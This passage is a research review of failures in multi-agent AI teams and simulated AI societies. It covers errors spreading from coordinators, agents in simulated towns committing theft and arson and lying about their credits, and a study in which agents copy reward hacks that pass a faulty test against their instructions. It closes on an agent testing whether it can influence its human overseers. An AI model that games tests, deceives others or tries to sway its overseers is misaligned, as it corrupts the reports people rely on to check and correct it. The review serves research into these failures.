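In the main tests by Huang and colleagues, the faulty member was always a worker, so the hierarchical teams' small losses were measured with a judge that worked properly. In a smaller coding test, they instead introduced faults in an agent that assigns tasks. A two-agent team scored 25.3% with a faulty task-giver and 29.3% with a faulty worker. A five-agent team scored 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. The faulty task-giver did more harm than the faulty worker in both teams, though neither team was one of the hierarchical systems.

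Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested centralised teams in *From Spark to Fire*. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it.

| Centralised system | Error starts with the coordinator | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% of agents | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% of agents | 9.7% |

Workers' errors had to pass through the coordinator, which stopped most of them from spreading, but the coordinator's own error reached every agent. These figures measure how many agents adopted the error, not how much it damaged the final result.

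Distributed teams were vulnerable too. When the error began with the first agent to receive the task, it spread through chains one step at a time and through peer networks within about three messages. In five of the six systems tested, including some with a reviewer, every agent eventually adopted it. Xie and colleagues explain this partly by repetition. If each message has an independent 40% chance of convincing an agent, hearing the error from three other agents will convince it 78% of the time.

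Coordinators also fail when researchers don't induce the failure. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of failure in four centralised systems, for research, coding, web browsing and document search. Workers caused 32.4% of the failures, and the coordinator caused most of the rest. Models built for long reasoning often did well alone but badly as coordinators, apparently because the growing record of the team's work made it harder for them to decide what to do next.

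This seems to conflict with a result from Kim and colleagues, who mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark. In centralised teams from all three companies, strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. Both findings could be true if coordinators cause most failures but a generally stronger model isn't much better at coordinating.

Engineers can design a team to recover when its coordinator crashes. In *PANDA* (2026), a design for fault-tolerant teams, the coordinator replaces workers that stop responding, and a program outside the team can watch the coordinator. Another agent keeps a copy of the plan so that a new coordinator can continue from there. This works much less well when the coordinator keeps running but makes bad decisions. *OrchestraBench* (2026) notes that a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer, so nobody knows that anything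 needs replacing. The copy of the plan also contains any mistakes that were in the original.

### When flat teams do better

A more recent experiment appears to reverse Huang and colleagues' ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents so that some were lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date. They did this in more than 29,000 runs, using 100 tasks and three models. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchical teams.

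Most of the difference comes from how the teams labelled "flat" and "hierarchical" were built. The flat team was a chain with one extra link, unaffected by the fault, that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. The hierarchical team was one supervisor with one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test struck the message that the flat team could also send by its extra link. Flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others when that message was lost, but the difference was less than 0.7 points when an earlier message was lost.

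The extra link still mattered far more than the choice of model. In matched tests, switching to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%. Of the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of a problem, and this rose to 76% when part of a message was missing.

Other results also favour direct contact between agents. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), with GPT-4.1 mini, 96% to 100% of test facts survived when agents could reach each other directly, compared with 78% in a branching tree and 50% where several branches merged. A deep hierarchy may therefore lose information that its top manager needs to catch a mistake. A survey of medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), cites research in which decentralised teams absorbed local errors, while teams that shared one pool of information were the most vulnerable.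 *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence on flat and hierarchical teams contradictory.

These results contradict each other less if whether a team is centralised or distributed matters less than whether it has a second source of the same information and an agent that compares the two sources. The debate system and the flat team with the spare link had both. The second source must also be free of the first one's fault. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that an error in the input that all the agents shared cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while an error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4.

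### Which failures go with which layout

Reid and colleagues match six types of failure to four layouts. These are a single agent, a coordinator with specialised workers, a "swarm" of agents that pursue one goal without a leader, and a "task force" in which each agent has its own lasting job, such as a company's staffing, finance or computer support. The table gives their ratings, which are expert judgments rather than measurements, for the three kinds of team.

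| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Coordinator and workers | Swarm | Task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent's slip becomes the basis of the others' work. | High | High | High |
| Miscommunication | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles. | High | High | High |
| Monoculture | Similar models fail on the same input. | High | High | High |
| Conformity | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. | Lower | High | High |
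| Wrong assumptions about others | An agent misjudges what another knows, wants or will do. | Lower | High | High |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own goal sensibly, but the group does worse. | Lower | Lower | High |

The team with a coordinator looks safest in the table, but Reid and colleagues also warn that the coordinator's weaknesses can hold back the whole team. The workers generally don't see the full task, which makes it hard for them to notice a bad plan.

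Of these layouts, the task force is the closest to a multipolar world, since its agents can have different goals and compete for limited resources. But one organisation sets up all the agents and controls what they can use. Reid and colleagues deliberately exclude competitive markets and agents that belong to rivals.

The experiments are narrower still, because all the agents in a team work on one task for one owner. Faulty agents make mistakes or repeat false information, but none gains power when another fails, and none can build up strength for a later attack. The results may apply most directly to the inside of a dominant AI. If it consisted of thousands of cooperating agents, it would also need a layout, and an error at its centre could spread to all of them with nobody outside able to correct it.

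## What do simulated societies of AI agents show?

In a simulated society, each agent has its own role, memory and property, whereas the agents in a work team share one task and one owner. Agents in a simulated society can help, rob or ignore one another. These simulations can last for thousands of actions, long enough for agents to start feuds and pass laws.

### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built at the company Emergence AI. Ten agents live there for up to 15 days. They can visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, and they keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. Each agent's instructions list all the other residents and where they are. Four background agents, which the residents cannot see, process proposals, write a daily newspaper, and review blog posts and code.

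Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits. Agents earn these by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give each other credits or steal them. At the town hall, agents can propose new laws, new tools or the removal of a resident, and a proposal passes with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software allows all three and doesn't automatically penalize them.

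Four of the towns ran on one model each. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five began with the same roles, rules and resources. The crime figures in the table come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a shorter account on the company's website.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Votes and dissent | Articles added to the constitution |
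|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | A moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | A few proposals before the town died out | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Many votes, with the most dissent | 15 |

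*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports, from the original logs, that the agents appear to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. The Gemini town lost nobody despite having the most crimes, while the agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed almost none and all died because they neglected to keep themselves alive. Crime therefore does not explain the deaths, although the headline of a Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), mentions the Grok town's crimes and extinction together.

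Agents in the Claude town also lied. Akkil and colleagues searched the logs for lies and checked them against the credit records. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town in which an agent told another that it had no credits left when it did, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These figures can't be used to rank the models by honesty, because one appeal sent to five agents counted as five cases and the Grok town lasted only four days.

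The Claude agents also disagreed very little. They passed about a dozen laws within the first day, including a tax on inactivity. Their 98% approval rate is weak evidence that the laws were good, because copies of a model tend to share its errors.

### The same models in mixed company

For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of its actions that were crimes among agents running the same model with the share in the mixed town.

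| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour moves towards the norms of the agents around it. On this view, calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and rougher ones made the Claude agents behave slightly worse.

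The evidence about Claude consists of three crimes by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings. After Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town. Kade may have been retaliating rather than adopting its neighbours' norms, but in either case a test among copies of Claude would not have revealed the behaviour.

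The fall in Grok's crime rate is much larger, but the agents' roles may explain part of it. One role, a "conflict mediator" called Anchor, is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation. Anchor was a Grok agent in the Grok town but a Gemini agent in the mixed one. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues later ran all-Grok towns, Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another.

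The role doesn't explain everything, since Anchor committed only three crimes in the mixed town when it ran on Gemini. The other two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. To separate the effects of model and role, researchers would have to rotate the roles among the models. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) identifies the opposite gap in some earlier research, which varied the agents' characters but not their models.

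It is also unclear whether mixing the models made the town better or worse. If each agent had fared as its model did in a single-model town, five would have survived instead of three. The mixed town would have had about 260 crimes at the average rate per agent in the single-model towns. The company's website reports 352, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 237, and neither explains the difference.

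### How much would another run differ?

Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each kind of town several times and that the broad outcome was consistent, but they published only one representative run of each. They make no statistical claims about which model is better.

One run per condition is not enough to separate a model's effect from chance. The ten agents in a town react to each other, and one early punch can start a feud that draws in the rest, so they count as a single observation. If every town had a 50% chance of dying out, whatever its model, there would be a 38% chance that exactly two of four towns survived, as happened with the single-model towns. If two models had five towns each, and every town survived under one model and died out under the other, chance would be a poor explanation, because with the same 50% odds a split that clean, in either direction, would occur only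 about once in five hundred attempts.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran 95 towns of Grok agents, including 16 pilots. They did not have the original software, so they rebuilt the town from the published instructions and logs. Their version had 39 tools and ran for two or three simulated days, with energy and other time-based rules running five times as fast. It also used a newer Grok model because the original had been retired. In the first two pilots, every agent died from lack of energy, so the researchers added paid work.

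They then ran three towns of ten agents each in which, as in the original, nothing enforced the rules. The town with the most crimes, 33, also had the most survivors, seven. The other two had only four crimes between them but ended with two and three survivors. The population therefore collapsed to less than half in two of the three towns, but no town lost all its agents.

Crime varied even more in a later version of the town, which rewarded crimes and punished those that agents reported and could prove. Five runs with Grok agents under the same rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. A researcher who saw only one run could have concluded that the agents were peaceful or lawless, depending on the run.

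Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted their town until it behaved like the original Grok town, so these runs are not an independent replication. They do show how much two single runs can differ when the model and the rules are the same. They can't show whether, if run again, the Claude town would stay peaceful or the mixed town would lose most of its agents.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, a narrow kind of misconduct in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The study involved far more repetition, with 17 experiments, 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

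The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to use tricks aimed at the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file showed each agent the code its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the file was often enough, and raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

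Catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then each saw one of the cheats, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the example had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

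Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours but not whether the check had accepted it. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Cheating on the first problem increased every round. By the last round, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings. Across all rounds of that problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

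The habit did not always last. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. In a smaller experiment without a network, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

### What contagion does to mutual checks

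Most of Vaid's agents copied the misconduct they saw, whereas the argument that many AIs will keep each other in check assumes they would object to it. Agents that start out independent might therefore come to fail together by copying each other, even if they don't share a flaw from training.

Suppose each of sixteen agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating. On average, about one of them cheats, and at least one does so 69% of the time. Openness is supposed to let agents catch each other's misconduct, but it also lets them learn how to cheat. If nearly all of them copy a cheater they can see, the team may contain fifteen cheaters instead of about one.

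This doesn't show that a single AI would be safer. An agent that did sixteen jobs in a row would also have a 69% chance of cheating at least once, and it might then repeat what had worked. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 copied it, compared with all 84 when it was shown as a teammate's. Cheating may therefore spread through a group only slightly more readily than it persists in a single agent.

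Vaid's experiments can't settle this because each lone agent did only one job, with no history. A fuller comparison would give one agent and a team the same jobs, total computing power and flawed test, then count how many cheats each produced and how many an outside reviewer caught. The instructions would also have to match. In the first teams, a third of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, because they had been told that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were told the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated.

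The strongest evidence for diversity in this study is that Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy other agents' cheating. Agents like it might prevent cheating from spreading through a network, particularly if they also warned their neighbours. But all of Vaid's networks ran on a single model, so this remains untested. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

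### Why a town of copies is not a singleton

A town where every agent runs on Claude is a monoculture but not a singleton, because its agents have separate memories, credits and roles, and none can stop all the others from acting. In the Grok town, ten agents running the same model punched, threatened and robbed each other. Only the software that determines which actions are possible has a singleton's degree of control in Emergence World.

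The Claude town slightly resembles one of Bostrom's singletons without a ruler, in which everybody holds the same basic values. Its agents agreed on almost everything and could vote to remove a resident, but they never faced a serious threat. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can introduce a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage, but they report no such test in their comparison of the five towns.

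The comparison among the five towns is therefore between uniform populations and a varied one. Each town has ten agents and no supreme authority. To represent a singleton, researchers would have to put one agent in charge of all ten residents, or give one agent the power to block the others' actions.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did test a limited central authority. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation, with four agents, run the system that blocked crimes and judged complaints. There were no crimes in the five runs where that organisation was honest. In five other runs, they programmed it to exempt its own agents and make false accusations. Its agents then committed 71 crimes, all 42 complaints against them failed, and the authority punished innocent agents 55 times.

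The dishonest authority succeeded because of how the researchers programmed it, but that programming did not determine how the agents responded. The agents outside the cheating organisation kept complaining even though every complaint failed, and they complained more often on day two than on day one. No agent proposed removing any of the organisation's members, though every agent could have. Two simulated days left little time to organise resistance, but the result gives some support to the fear that agents living under a bad central power will not correct it.

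### The case for larger experiments

Alignment research has mostly studied individual AIs, but how a society of AIs turns out depends both on what each AI is like and on how they interact. Proponents of simulating whole societies argue that some dangers may appear only when many agents interact, and that simple mathematical models will miss them. Armies use war games and epidemiologists use agent-based simulations for similar reasons.

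Researchers could change one institution at a time, such as an audit, a voting rule or a negotiation procedure, and see whether the change led to concentrated power or endless retaliation. They could also test the AI systems that companies intend to release, whereas a simulation of human society has to use stand-ins for people. Even if one AI eventually defeats all the others, the earlier competition may influence what the winner is like.

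Such experiments would be most useful if no AI suddenly pulls far ahead, if developers can align individual AIs reasonably well, and if capable AIs would need help to solve their coordination problems. Someone who expects one system to take over within weeks has much less reason to run these experiments.

One objection is that fifteen-day runs may be long enough for a feud but too short for a slow build-up of power. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run for more than a year. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that it began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day on goals such as running online shops. But Kozobarich describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, and there is no second village to compare it with.

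The towns also have only ten residents, so one aggressive agent can determine the crime rate, and there is little room for large coalitions. Credits in Emergence World keep an agent alive but don't make it more intelligent, so a rich agent cannot use them to build the growing lead that the timing models describe.

Invented rules are a more serious problem because they can produce the behaviour that researchers then report as a discovery. Agents in Emergence World need "influence", and their instructions list punching and intimidating others as ways to gain it, but also warn that violence is a crime. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern in a simulation does not identify the rule that produced it. To find the cause, researchers have to change the suspected rule and measure what happens.

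Even rewording the agents' instructions can change a simulation's results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 30 times for each version of the instructions. Rewriting the description of the same character reduced cooperation from 98% to 23%. The average effect was only 27 percentage points when the model played against opponents with fixed strategies, so the interaction between the two copies greatly amplified it. The same happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but DeepSeek's model was slightly less sensitive when it played against a copy of itself. Few studies check whether such changes alter their results, according to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026).

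Repeating a simulation with the same instructions would not reveal this problem, and varying everything soon becomes expensive. Testing five institutions on four populations, with three wordings and ten runs of each combination, would take 600 simulated towns. Researchers would also have to interpret the logs, probably with help from other AIs. Access to the real internet makes a simulation more realistic, but also more dangerous when the agents are capable.

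The largest limitation of these simulations is that their agents are less capable than the AIs the debate is about. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models instead of each company's best, and some of the Grok agents died with unspent credits because they didn't recharge. The behavior of such agents is weak evidence of how AIs that could plan for months to disable every rival would act. More capable agents may also behave differently because they know people are watching. Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, had already begun testing whether its public posts could influence the humans running the simulation.
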